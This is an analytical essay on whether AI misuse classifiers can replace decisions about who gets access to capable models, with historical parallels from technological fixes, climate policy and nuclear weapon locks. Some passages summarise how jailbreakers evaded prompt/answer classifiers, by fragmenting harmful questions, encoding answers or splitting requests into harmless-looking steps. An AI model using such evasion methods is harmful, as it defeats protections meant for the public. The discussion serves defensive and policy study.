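# Technical safeguards and the governance of access to AI systems

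## Safeguards, access decisions and what it would mean for one to replace the other

AI developers limit the misuse of their most capable models through technical safeguards and access decisions. Technical safeguards are measures in an AI system or its service that limit what users can get from it, whoever they are. Access decisions determine which people, organisations or countries may use a capability and on what terms.

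Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, launched together in June 2026, show the difference between a safeguard and an access decision. Both are the same underlying model. If someone asks Fable 5 to write an exploit for a software flaw, a misuse classifier (a separate, smaller AI system that reads requests and answers and blocks those it judges dangerous) stops it from responding, and a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles the request as a fallback. This happens whether the request comes from a criminal or from the engineer who has to repair the flaw. Mythos 5 will write the exploit, but only for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The two products cost the same at launch, so access to Mythos 5 depended on being on a list, not on paying more. Anthropic has kept this arrangement in later versions, and according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the Fable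 and Mythos of late 2026 also share one underlying model.

Whether the classifiers could make the list unnecessary depends on what a developer can know when a request comes in and on what "replace" means.

### How a request passes through a hosted model

Fable 5 is a hosted model, so users can reach it only through the developer's or a cloud provider's servers. The developer can therefore act before, during and after each exchange.

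Access decisions begin with the account, and some AI developers check who holds it. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, some users have to show a physical government ID and perhaps take a live selfie. An outside firm, Persona, holds the images. Organisations must also give a legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also asks some users for a government ID, according to its page *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* These checks are occasional, so developers know far less about most accounts.

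Sharma, Tong and colleagues described a design in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that uses one classifier to screen the model's input and another to screen its output. They trained both on artificial examples generated from written rules. For chemistry, the rules permit explaining the properties of household chemicals and forbid help with purifying restricted ones. The input classifier reads the whole prompt and can block it before the model produces anything.

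A prompt that gets through reaches the model, which the developer has trained to decline certain kinds of requests (refusal training). The model can consider the purpose a user claims, but it has only the user's word for it.

As an answer appears, the output classifier estimates $p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})$ after each token (a word or part of a word). This is the probability that the full answer will be harmful, given the first $T'$ tokens. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the service cuts the answer off. The cutoff also depends on the surrounding software. During testing, an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

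Attackers found a weakness in classifiers that judge the prompt and the answer separately. They scattered pieces of a harmful question through harmless-looking text, or had the model answer in a code that made no sense without the prompt. In response, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced a classifier that judges the answer together with the prompt. Because this takes more computation, a less demanding test first examines the model's internal activity and passes only suspicious exchanges to the classifier.

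Some misuse is visible only across many exchanges. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes software that summarizes individual interactions and then examines the summaries for patterns across an account. The company can respond with warnings or, in severe cases, close the account. To help detect such patterns, Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days. OpenAI uses much the same layers: trained refusals, classifiers, and detection after the fact.

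The developer can learn who is asking when the account opens, and can use that information when it reviews the account later. In between, the classifiers and the model work on text. The developer can also look up the account and set the safeguards to match, as in trusted access programmes, where vetted users get a model with some safeguards removed. OpenAI's published table for its programme, Daybreak, lists the same model with "standard safeguards" for one tier of users and "reduced refusals" for another. With GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, OpenAI also checks whether the model's behaviour matches the user's authorisation, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. By default, requests through its programming interface must also come from approved networks.

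An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone can run and alter it. Users run the model on their own machines, so the developer has no accounts to check and no traffic to monitor. Classifiers run only if the user installs them. The published parameters retain the effects of refusal training, but users can alter those too.

### Two kinds of error, and why better reading does not remove them

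A safeguard can fail by blocking a harmless request (a false positive) or by letting a harmful one through (a false negative). A jailbreak is a method of deliberately causing false negatives, so that a model answers requests its safeguards should block. Sharma and colleagues worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of requests in a dangerous field. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice who cannot check the answers needs reliable help with nearly all of them.

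Better engineering has reduced both errors. The 2025 classifiers raised the share of refusals in ordinary Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points, and Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.05% for the newer version. In 1,700 hours of attempted attacks on the newer version, nobody got answers to all eight test questions that were comparable in detail to an unprotected model's. The researchers tested the product of their own company, Anthropic, and they write that no defence is perfectly robust.

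Better classifiers cannot eliminate every error, because many capabilities are dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Either a vaccine researcher or someone who wants a virus to escape immunity might ask it. An attacker can also split an obviously harmful request into a series of such questions, each of which looks harmless by itself.

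Suppose a thousand people send that question and one of them means harm. Blocking it produces 999 false positives, and answering it produces one false negative. No improvement in reading the text changes those figures, since all thousand sent the same text. If $q$ is the share of senders who mean harm, $H$ the damage that follows from answering one of them, and $B$ the benefit lost by blocking one of the others, then a developer who simply adds up expected costs will block the question when

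$$qH > (1-q)B.$$

Vetting splits senders into groups with different values of $q$ without changing $H$ or $B$. People with a biosafety certificate should have a lower $q$ than the public, so it can make sense to answer them and block everyone else.

Wybitul proposes a system that would let anyone ask for basic knowledge but require an ID check for moderately risky material and a professional certificate for the riskiest. If a developer asks for verification only where it would otherwise have refused, legitimate users lose nothing, because they can still accept the refusal instead of proving who they are. This is a good argument within its limits, but the proposal is untested. Wybitul also acknowledges that the system ties real names to sensitive questions and can shut out capable researchers in countries that issue no suitable certificate.

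### The forms of an access decision, and who makes it

Vetting can be elaborate. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, for example, has three tiers. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, which covers defensive work. The middle tier is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks to test systems, and Anthropic asks them for evidence such as professional accreditation. The top tier covers tests on systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews applications for it with the US government. Some activities, such as extortion, are forbidden in every tier, so safeguards still apply to approved users.

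Other access decisions need no vetting. In June 2026 Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline to comply with a directive from President Trump that barred foreign nationals from using them (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Age is a simpler criterion, and Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* sets the minimum age for the consumer product at 18.

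| Form | What it depends on | Who can make it | An example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Ability to pay | Developer, cloud provider; government through subsidies | A $1 billion OpenAI programme subsidises access for public agencies and essential services with few resources, as International Business Times reports |
| Region | Where the user is | Developer, cloud provider, government | Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations after government approval |
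| Age | Date of birth | Developer, legislature | Anthropic may require an age check by an outside firm |
| Vetting | Identity, qualifications, purpose | Developer, government, public body | Anthropic admits testing firms that hold recognised accreditation |
| Licence | Agreement to terms, or an official permit | Developer by contract; legislature or public body by law | Anthropic forbids programme members to serve customers without separate approval |
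| Export control | Nationality or destination | Government, under powers from a legislature | The June 2026 directive that O'Brien describes |

A developer can also limit what a user receives. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos 5 in the background and give the customer a finished patch. The customer benefits from the capability but cannot ask the model for an exploit, so the safeguard is hard to separate from the access decision.

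All of this counts as AI governance, which *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) defines as the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI. Collective decisions, of which statutes are the standard example, are a narrower category. People reach them through a public process, they bind everyone, and those affected can contest them.

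The Cyber Verification Program publishes its criteria, and rejected applicants may reapply after seven days. But the programme binds only Anthropic's customers, and Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Before the programme took its present form, organisations spent two months lobbying the company for access to an earlier Mythos model, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

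Government officials can also decide who gets access at their own discretion, without a collective decision, as the Trump administration did. Later in June 2026 OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the administration had approved, and said that it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", as O'Brien reports. The administration's "trusted partner" programme gave companies early use of the most advanced models, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes the uncertainty around membership. A collective decision is not always better, because a legislature can draw up a bad list and will usually take longer than a company would.

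### Three meanings of "replace"

A safeguard might replace an access decision in the sense of *prevention*, by stopping as much harm as an access rule would have. Whether it does is a factual question, though hard to measure, and a fair comparison must also count the failures of access rules. A classifier that skilled attackers occasionally defeat may still prevent more harm than a carelessly kept list of approved users. A vetted employee can turn malicious, and a thief can take over a vetted account. Because of the second risk, Anthropic requires organisations in its programme to replace their access keys at least every seven days.

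A safeguard might also replace the access decision in the sense of *distribution*, by settling who should benefit from a capability and who should bear the risk. Test results cannot settle that question. In the inequality above, the harm $H$ falls largely on strangers, such as the patients of a hospital under cyberattack, while the lost benefit $B$ falls on legitimate users and the people they serve. Adding the two together requires first deciding how much one group's risk counts against another group's loss. The losses also differ among legitimate users. Many cyber defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), while a user who writes essays might never notice the same classifiers.

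The last sense is *buying time*, where the safeguard only has to hold until people can make a proper decision. This is the most modest of the three claims, but it still requires that the safeguard last long enough and that somebody work on the decision in the meantime. If people put the decision off because the safeguard makes it seem less urgent, the result is deferral. Access rules can also buy time. Anthropic says its restricted release of the first Mythos model gave defenders time to repair flaws before similar models became widely available.

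A safeguard can prevent misuse without settling who should benefit from a capability, as a case from gene therapy shows. Some gene therapies use the shell of a harmless virus to carry genetic material into a patient's cells. Anthropic tested whether its models could predict how a genetic change affects the assembly of that shell, and its Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models. The company warned that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus, so it made Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8 on most requests about biology and chemistry. If the classifiers caught every such request, an attacker would get nothing from Fable 5 beyond what Opus 4.8 offers. This would prevent misuse at least as well as a list of approved users, which would let some people through. But the gene therapy researcher would get no more than the attacker, and patients who might have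 benefited from the research would also lose out.

Blocking everybody could be seen as a decision about distribution, namely that nobody should have the capability for now, and for some capabilities that may be the right decision. But Anthropic did not defend the block that way. It said that it wanted to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, even if that meant overly broad safeguards, and in the same announcement it promised a trusted access programme for a small number of life scientists. The classifiers provided no basis for choosing those scientists.

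## Technological fixes, postponed decisions and politics built into devices

People argued about whether engineering can replace a political decision long before AI classifiers existed. Since the 1960s, engineers and policy scholars have disputed the value of technological fixes, which use engineering to solve social problems with little or no change in people's behaviour or institutions. Climate researchers have studied how promised technologies lead to postponed decisions. Philosophers, sociologists and lawyers have studied how somebody's political choice can take effect through ordinary objects, from bridges to door closers.

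### Weinberg's question

According to Johnston's *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (2018), the physicist Alvin Weinberg coined the term "technological fix" in 1965. Weinberg had helped design the first nuclear reactors during the Second World War and by 1965 was director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre in Tennessee. In his speech *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), which seven periodicals printed within about a year, he asked "to what extent can social problems be circumvented by reducing them to technological problems?" By social engineering he meant using law, education and moral appeals to change how people behave.

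Weinberg was looking for devices that would either remove a social problem without changing anyone's attitudes or make the problem easier to resolve. Only the second kind leaves someone with a further decision to make.

Weinberg preferred engineering partly because it requires fewer people to agree. Solving a social problem means persuading a great many people to behave differently, often against their immediate interests. *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (Weinberg, 1966), an earlier version of the speech, points out that President Kennedy decided almost single-handedly to send a man to the moon, and that this was enough to start the programme. Technical success is also easier to recognise. A hydrogen bomb either goes off or it doesn't, whereas nobody can say exactly when a city's air is clean enough.

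The simplest example predates Weinberg's term. *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All* (Johnston, 2018) recounts a story that Howard Scott, who led an interwar movement that wanted engineers to run society, liked to tell about streetcars. Passengers kept falling off the crowded outside platforms, and laws, policing and public education did little to stop them. Scott said that engineers solved the problem by building cars without platforms, so nobody had to persuade passengers to behave differently.

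Weinberg's own examples of technological fixes were more ambitious. He argued that mass production had reduced poverty without the revolution Marx expected, because there was now enough to go around even though the distribution remained unfair by Marxist standards. He also argued that the hydrogen bomb had made large wars less likely by frightening leaders, while centuries of religious teaching meant to make people good had not ended war. In his contraception example, an intrauterine device required less willpower than the pill because a woman had to decide once instead of every day.

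His argument about water is better than any of these. Weinberg conceded that cities had usually dealt with shortages by taking water from people who were too poor or too weak to prevent it. Engineers could avoid this by desalting seawater. He also asked what right experts had to tell people to give up their lawns and swimming pools if there was another way. If desalted water was cheap enough, the fix would end the dispute over who gets water, rather than hide it, by producing more. Weinberg expected huge nuclear desalting plants on dry coasts within ten to twenty years. He later expanded the idea into a scheme for agricultural and industrial regions around reactors, but the Johnson administration did not pursue it.

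Weinberg's proposal for preventing riots looks much worse today. In August 1965, harsh police treatment of a Black motorist set off a week of unrest in Watts, a neighbourhood of Los Angeles. Two days after it ended, Weinberg wrote to one of President Johnson's advisers, suggesting that the government air-condition slum dwellings because riots seemed to come in the hottest weather. In another letter he put the cost at $40 million for about 150,000 homes. His published speech mentions the idea only as "really fanciful", but Johnston found that he went on to lobby the administration for air-conditioned low-income housing. Even if heat affects when people riot, air conditioning does nothing about racism, poverty or lack of opportunity. Weinberg knew this, but hoped to make riots less likely for long enough that "more profound social changes" could improve matters permanently.

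### What Weinberg conceded, and what his critics added

Weinberg admitted that technological fixes tend to be "incomplete and metastable" and "to replace one social problem with another". A metastable fix holds only until something disturbs it strongly enough, and his example was the peace that the hydrogen bomb had imposed. He expected critics to say that fixes were temporary, created new problems and required political action to put into effect. He agreed, and wrote that "Technology will never replace social engineering", although he thought that engineering could give society more options and more time.

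The critics Johnston describes mainly disputed which problems were suitable for technological fixes. The sociologists Eugene Burns and Kenneth Studer accepted safer cars and the polio vaccine, because these fitted values people already held. They thought poverty was much less tractable, partly because people judge their situation by comparing it with other people's, and would still do so if production rose. Richard Meier, a planner who had promoted technological solutions before Weinberg did, warned that earlier industrial complexes like the ones Weinberg proposed had failed because their planners neglected laws, customs, education and management. The philosopher Arne Naess argued that technological fixes look reasonable because people have already defined the problem narrowly.

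Johnston points out that a woman can start or stop taking a pill on her own, but an intrauterine device involves a medical authority. The intrauterine device requires less of the user and therefore gives more control to the expert.

Weinberg replied that social remedies also have unforeseen side effects, and that they go wrong more often than technical ones because they try to address the underlying problem. This is a fair reply. Someone who rejects a technical safeguard because it is imperfect still has to show that their proposed law or list of approved users would work better.

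The sociologist Amitai Etzioni defended technological fixes more cautiously. In *Technological Shortcuts to Social Change* (1973), he and Richard Remp examined methadone for heroin addiction, a drug that makes alcoholics ill if they drink, breath tests for drivers, and gun control. Against the usual complaint that such measures treat symptoms, they argued that society often lacks the knowledge or the money to remove the underlying causes, so a partial remedy that is available now can be worth having. Methadone does not remove whatever led someone to heroin, but it may let them hold down a job in the meantime, and researchers can check whether it does. The same reasoning supports AI safeguards, because no school or law will remove every wish to do harm.

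### When a fix works

Daniel Sarewitz, a professor of science and society, and the economist Richard Nelson tried to predict which problems have technological fixes. In a 2008 article in *Nature*, they compared two heavily researched fields, childhood vaccination and the teaching of reading, and drew three rules from the comparison.

Hill's *Three rules for technological fixes* quotes the rule that the technology must "largely embody the cause–effect relationship connecting problem to solution". A vaccine contains almost everything needed to prevent the disease, so it works reliably even in what Sarewitz and Nelson call "a notoriously dysfunctional health care system", according to ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*. By contrast, the results of a method of teaching reading depend on the teacher, the child and the school, so a method that succeeds in one place may fail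 in another.

People must also be able to judge the effects by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria. Pielke points out in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix* that the United States had almost 58,000 cases of polio in a single year in the early 1950s and none in 2000. With figures like these, doctors, parents, insurers and regulators can work together even if they agree on little else. No method of teaching reading has achieved comparable agreement, despite a century of trying.

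The remaining rule is that research helps most when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists. Vaccination began more than two centuries ago with trial, error and folk wisdom, and researchers have built on it ever since. Research on teaching reading has no such core to build on. Improvement is much harder when people have to apply knowledge through training, incentives and organisations instead of through a device.

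The rule about agreed criteria is the hardest for preventive measures to meet. Pielke notes that successful vaccination may weaken the evidence for it, since most people alive today have never seen anyone with polio. Polio figures from before the vaccine are at least available for comparison. When an AI developer blocks a request for help with a weapon, nobody can observe whether an attack would have followed. The developer can count blocked requests and failed jailbreaks, but these counts measure how the safeguard performs rather than how much harm it prevented.

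Sarewitz and Nelson thought a good fix has a political advantage because it lets people solve a problem while keeping their different values and interests. Two parents who disagree about the role of the state may both want their children to avoid measles. A fix offers "technical resolution" but no "moral absolution", in phrases Pielke quotes. It has this political advantage only while everyone wants the same result. Contraception prevents unwanted pregnancies, but people who object to the behaviour that leads to them think it makes matters worse.

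The rules leave some of the choice to politics. The economists Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz, who analysed the rules formally, treat them as a way to screen technologies within a wider process of choice and policy-making. Sarewitz and Nelson's own use of the rules shows why that wider process matters. Hill reports that the two concluded that climate research should concentrate on machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air rather than on low- or zero-emission energy sources. These machines act directly on the gas that causes the problem, but other scholars have come to see the promise of carbon removal as a reason governments put off cutting emissions.

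### Buying time and putting off decisions

Weinberg thought the most valuable thing technology could offer was time for a society to change gradually instead of violently, but people have to use that time. His air conditioners would have served their purpose if the government had dealt with the causes of the riots while the streets were calm, but they would have made things worse if the government had taken the calm as a reason to delay.

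Governments have long postponed decisions on climate policy while they waited for a technology. McLaren and Markusson's *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets* divides this history into five periods. In each one, governments and experts expressed the target in a new way, and new technologies were promised as a way to make it affordable. Carbon capture, which appears in several periods, means trapping carbon dioxide at a power station and storing it underground. If the power station burns plants, which absorb carbon dioxide as they grow, this should reduce the amount in the air.

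| Period and main summits | How people expressed the target | Technologies promised | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Stabilising greenhouse gases | Nuclear power, energy efficiency, forests that absorb carbon | Britain's nuclear revival produced one additional plant |
| Kyoto, 1997 | Percentage cuts in emissions | Efficiency, switching fuels, carbon capture | Capture got little further than research facilities |
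| Copenhagen, 2009 | Concentration of gases in the air | Carbon capture on fossil fuels, and early proposals for capture with plant fuels | Use of carbon capture remained negligible |
| Durban and Doha, 2011–2012 | A total budget of carbon dioxide | Carbon removal, mainly capture with plant fuels | Most removal remained imaginary |
| Paris, 2015 | A limit on temperature | More kinds of removal, including machines that filter the air | Removal remained unproven when they wrote |

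Much of the delay came about through computer models that look for the cheapest way to reach a climate target. Such models discount future costs, which means that they count a dollar spent later as less than a dollar spent now. Suppose that it costs $c_M$ to avoid emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide today and $c_R$ to remove a tonne in $T$ years' time. With a yearly discount rate $r$, a model that treats the two as equivalent will choose to wait when

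$$\frac{c_R}{(1+r)^T} < c_M.$$

As an invented example, at a discount rate of 5% a year, a removal that costs $300 in fifty years counts as about $26 today. The model will therefore select it over any present cut that costs more than $26. This may be a sensible saving if the removal happens, but if it doesn't, the gas stays in the air and harms people other than those who saved the money.

McLaren and Markusson describe how each technology began as a cheaper option and became one the plan depended on. Carbon capture entered the models because it allowed a slower move away from coal. The prospect of adding it later helped companies keep building fossil-fuel plants. As emissions kept rising, modellers could hardly reach their targets without assuming the future removal of large amounts of carbon dioxide. Scientists and modellers can make such promises in good faith, and the effect on policy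 may become visible only in hindsight.

Markusson, McLaren and Tyfield (2018), in *Towards a cultural political economy of mitigation deterrence by negative emissions technologies*, call this effect mitigation deterrence. They define it as the prospect that people will cut emissions less or later because somebody has introduced, or merely considered, another climate measure. Waiting for the alternative does little harm if it is just as good. Harm becomes more likely when decision makers overestimate how well the alternative can replace emission cuts, or when the original policy had several goals and the substitute serves only one. For instance, closing a coal plant reduces both carbon dioxide and the air pollution that makes people ill, but removing the same amount of carbon dioxide elsewhere does not reduce that pollution.

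The same condition applies to a classifier that prevents attacks as effectively as an access decision would but does not help share benefits or give people a way to object.

The climate evidence suggests but does not prove that promises caused the delay. Governments had other reasons to move slowly, including cost, public opposition and the 2008 financial crisis, and we cannot observe what they would have done without the promises. Markusson and colleagues accept that it is hard to tell how much deterrence occurs, though they cite research in which information about carbon removal appeared to reduce public support for emission cuts. McLaren and Markusson's history also concentrates on technologies that disappointed. Solar panels and wind turbines became far cheaper over the same decades, which made later climate policy easier.

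Supporters of a technology-first policy hope for that outcome. *The Hidden Risks of Energy Innovation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, sets out their argument that climate negotiations are fights over who must bear the burden, but that if clean energy becomes cheaper than dirty fuel, every country will want it and there will be no burden to share. Markusson, McLaren and colleagues, in *Life in the hole*, think it increasingly likely that the world will need carbon removal in any case to meet its climate targets, because emission cuts have been so slow.

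To judge whether a delay was useful or an evasion, it helps to know whether those responsible named the postponed decision at the start and set a date or an event that would force them to make it. Somebody should also be working on that decision, with a budget and the authority to finish. The claims made for the device should match its measured performance, and officials should be ready to act if it falls short. Good intentions don't settle the question, since sincere people can cause a harmful delay. Evasion becomes the more likely explanation when a promised technology fails and the response is another promise or an easier target.

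The value of a delay also depends on what choices people have when it ends. Cheaper solar panels gave people better choices, while a country that builds many new coal plants has fewer, because the plants' owners will want to run them for decades. The most persuasive evidence that a promised device contributed to a delay would come from comparing similar governments or companies, only some of which relied on the device. If those that relied on it then weakened their other plans, it probably contributed.

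### How a device can settle a political question

A device can also settle a political question instead of postponing it. The American political theorist Langdon Winner distinguished two ways this happens in his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* The design or arrangement of a device can settle an issue within a community. A technology may also require a particular kind of political order, or at least fit one kind much better than others.

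Robert Moses, the official who built many of New York's roads and parks, put low overpasses across the parkways on Long Island. They are Winner's best-known example of a device that settles an issue. Relying on Robert Caro's biography of Moses, Winner wrote that Moses wanted to keep out buses, and with them the poor and Black people who depended on public transport to reach places such as Jones Beach. Weinberg admired Winner's essays but, as Johnston remarks, seems to have missed the overpasses, the most striking technological fix in them.

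Nobody has to intend such a result. Winner also discussed a tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed. It was expensive and suited large farms, and within about a decade the number of tomato growers in the state fell from roughly 4,000 to 600. Winner thought the research had favoured people who already had money and influence, without anyone plotting against the small farmers.

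Winner's clearest example of a technology that requires a certain political order was the atomic bomb, which is so dangerous that whoever owns it needs a strict chain of command. Weinberg had hoped that nuclear power would make institutions less necessary, but late in his life he came close to agreeing with Winner. He wrote to a friend that nuclear energy "seems to do best where the underlying political structure is elitist", and he proposed putting reactors in guarded parks under a permanent body of specialists.

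Winner concluded that technical innovations resemble laws, because both set up a framework for public life that can last for generations. People have the most freedom when they first introduce a technology. Later, their equipment, investments and habits make it hard to change course. He thought that decisions about whether to have a technology and how to design it deserved as much attention as legislation. Unlike an engineer setting the height of a bridge, a legislature normally has to publish a bill, debate it and vote on it, and a later legislature can repeal it.

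Scholars disputed the story of the bridges in the journal *Social Studies of Science* in 1999. Bernward Joerges, a German sociologist, argued that Moses didn't need low bridges to keep buses out, because the law already barred buses and commercial vehicles from the parkways. Low overpasses were common on such roads, and people could reach the beaches by other routes. Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper produced a timetable for buses to Jones Beach and called the story an urban legend. They also argued that nobody can read an object's politics from its shape, because its effects depend on how people interpret and use it. The historian Thomas Campanella gave the story some support in 2017, when he reported that the overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway were, on average, about a foot lower than those on two comparable parkways. His measurements are consistent with Caro's account but can't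 establish a motive.

Winner's thesis does not depend on Moses's motive. A flight of stairs keeps out a person in a wheelchair whether or not the architect thought about it. Joerges's point about the law also helps show how devices differ from laws, because if New York had changed the law to allow buses on the parkways, tall buses still could not have passed under the bridges. Woolgar and Cooper's objection is also valid. A low bridge excludes very few people if there is another road to the beach, so understanding a device's political effects requires looking at the ways around it and who can use them.

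### Rules that people cannot break

The French sociologist Bruno Latour used the term "delegation" for how people hand tasks and rules over to objects. One of his examples, from a 1992 essay, is keeping a door shut in cold weather. A notice works only if everyone who passes through obeys it, and a porter has to stay attentive all day. A hydraulic door closer doesn't depend on good behaviour, but it can make the door too heavy for small children and old people to open. Because it applies the same force to everyone, it discriminates against them even though its designer did not intend this.

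Latour later wrote that a speed limit relies on drivers' concern for other people's safety, whereas a speed bump gives them a selfish reason to slow down, because they want to avoid damaging their cars. Delegating a rule to a device can therefore achieve its result without anyone agreeing to it. It can also remove the rule's exceptions. An ambulance driver may lawfully ignore a speed limit in an emergency, but a bump slows the ambulance as much as any other car. A misuse classifier has the same limitation if it can't distinguish an attacker from an engineer.

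People can sometimes reverse a rule that has been delegated to a device. American regulators required new cars of the 1974 model year to have a device that stopped the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Drivers hated it, and Congress abolished the requirement within the year. The repeal may have led to more deaths, so it was not obviously a good decision. But drivers knew who had imposed the device, and their elected representatives could remove the requirement.

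Software can make responsibility harder to see. In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig described law, social norms, markets and architecture as four things that regulate behaviour. By architecture he meant the way the physical world, or the code of a computer system, makes some actions easy and others impossible. Laws usually work by threatening punishment, but code can prevent the act itself. Lessig worried that a government could use code to achieve what it would not dare to put in a statute, and that citizens would not know whom to blame. A company can also use code to impose rules on millions of users without any of the procedures that constrain a legislature.

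Roger Brownsword, a British legal scholar, argues that a moral community needs room for people to do the right thing for the right reason, and that technical control can take this room away. For example, a golf club that wants members to keep their carts off the greens could put up a sign or buy carts that stop automatically at the edge. Only the sign lets members choose whether to respect the rule. Technical control can also prevent someone from breaking a rule in an emergency, or in protest against an unjust law.

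This argument is weaker where one violation could kill thousands of people. Few would want soldiers to be free to fire a nuclear weapon without orders, which is why engineers fit such weapons with locks. Brownsword himself accepts technical control more readily when it protects the conditions that everyone needs to live. Measures are harder to judge when they stop a few dangerous people by preventing many harmless people from doing something they have good reason to do.

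If devices can settle such matters, the people they affect should be heard during the design. Brookings' *Can We Design A Good Technical Fix?* argues this about technological fixes in general. It accepts that engineers need some independence, but says that people who aren't experts can answer questions about their own values, and that developers should ask them long before the work is finished. Customers have some influence because they can take their money elsewhere, but this doesn't protect people who never buy the product.

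### Four questions for any case

The following questions apply to access rules as well as technical safeguards, since a list of approved users can also fail to achieve its purpose or become an excuse for delay.

1. Does the device carry the cause and effect that matters? A vaccine acts on the body's response to the disease itself. A classifier may come close to this when almost any answer to a certain request would be dangerous, but not when the danger depends on who is asking. A list of users has to pass the same test, because a professional certificate is useful only if people who hold one are less likely to cause harm.

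2. Can people agree on what would count as success? A developer may point to the small number of jailbreaks, while a researcher points to the legitimate work that the safeguard prevented. Both can be right about the figures and still disagree about whether the safeguard is working. If so, better testing will not settle the matter.

3. What decision does the device postpone, and until when? Somebody should be able to name the decision, the person or body responsible for it, and the date or event that will bring it about. A safeguard may still be worth having if nobody can, but the claim that it buys time is then hard to believe.

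4. Whose choice does the device embody? This includes the choice to build it and the choice of whom it should stop. A company and a legislature might set a classifier to block exactly the same requests. The people it affects could campaign and vote to change the legislature's setting, but they could only ask the company to change its own.

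## Two older cases: locks on nuclear weapons and the 2011 bird flu papers

Two disputes from before the AI debate let us test these questions against known outcomes. In the 1960s the United States fitted coded locks to nuclear weapons it kept with its European allies. In 2011 American officials tried to withhold the details of two bird flu experiments from the public while giving them to scientists who needed them.

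### American bombs at allied bases

Even if Weinberg was right that the hydrogen bomb had made large wars less likely, someone still had to control who could detonate one. By 1960 the United States had placed nuclear weapons across Western Europe for allied forces to use in a war with the Soviet Union. The allies had aircraft and missiles, and American law required the United States to keep possession of the bombs and warheads, but some bombs were already aboard allied aircraft waiting on the runway.

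Five members of Congress inspected more than fifteen nuclear weapon installations in eight countries at the end of that year. Their leader, Chet Holifield, then wrote to President Kennedy on behalf of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961), which oversaw nuclear weapons for Congress. He called the custody system "fictional" and warned of accidental detonations and unauthorised use. At a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), he said that the United States had, for all practical purposes, turned the weapons over to friendly nations and kept only "token custody".

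Holifield worried most about countries with unstable governments, where spies or saboteurs might reach the weapons or rebellious officers might seize them in what he called a "Colonel's Revolt". He was thinking of France because he had just read that gunmen had put seven bullets through President de Gaulle's car. During the inspection, Harold Agnew, a physicist who advised the committee, had suggested an electronic device whose master control would stay in American hands. The weapons laboratories began developing it soon after the group came home.

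### How the lock works and what Kennedy ordered

The device became known as a permissive action link. Its exact design is secret, but the computer scientist Steven Bellovin worked out a likely one from public documents (*Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, 2004). A nuclear weapon needs high-voltage electricity to fire its detonators. The lock probably blocks that electricity until someone enters the right code, and a tamper-resistant skin around the lock and the electronics keeps people from wiring around it. Later models permanently disable the weapon after too many wrong codes.

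The first locks were cruder. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, described them in a May 1962 memorandum attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). Longer-range missiles and most bombs would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number to open. Bombs that could not easily take one would get a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug.

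Wiesner listed four possible purposes for such a lock, in order of technical difficulty, and did not claim that the available hardware could achieve them all.

| Possible aim | Wiesner's judgement |
|---|---|
| Stop a single deranged person | Existing measures did this in part, and the lock would probably make the protection decisive |
| Meet the legal and political requirements of US control | Outside his review |
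| Prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces during a crisis or battle | The lock would certainly deter it |
| Make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it | Impossible without a further device to destroy the weapon if anyone tampered with it |

He also estimated the cost of five versions of the programme. The smallest, at about $3 million, covered only the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the bombs for allied aircraft on alert. The largest, at about $23 million, covered every weapon in or bound for the NATO commands, including weapons held by American forces. Kennedy chose the largest on 6 June 1962.

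### What the lock left to politics

Once a weapon had a lock, a pilot, saboteur or rebellious colonel needed the code to set it off, though someone with enough skill could bypass the early locks. The locks gave the United States far more real control over its weapons than it had in 1960, but Kennedy's order did not specify who should hold the code.

Wiesner wrote that any level of command could hold the code. If a distant headquarters kept it, soldiers at the base would have to wait for it. If the American officer guarding the weapon had it, the weapon would be as ready as before, but the lock would add no protection against misuse by that officer. Wiesner offered this flexibility as a reassurance, since the government could always release the codes and return to the existing arrangements. Whether the locks concentrated control in Washington or left it largely where it was therefore depended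 on who held the codes.

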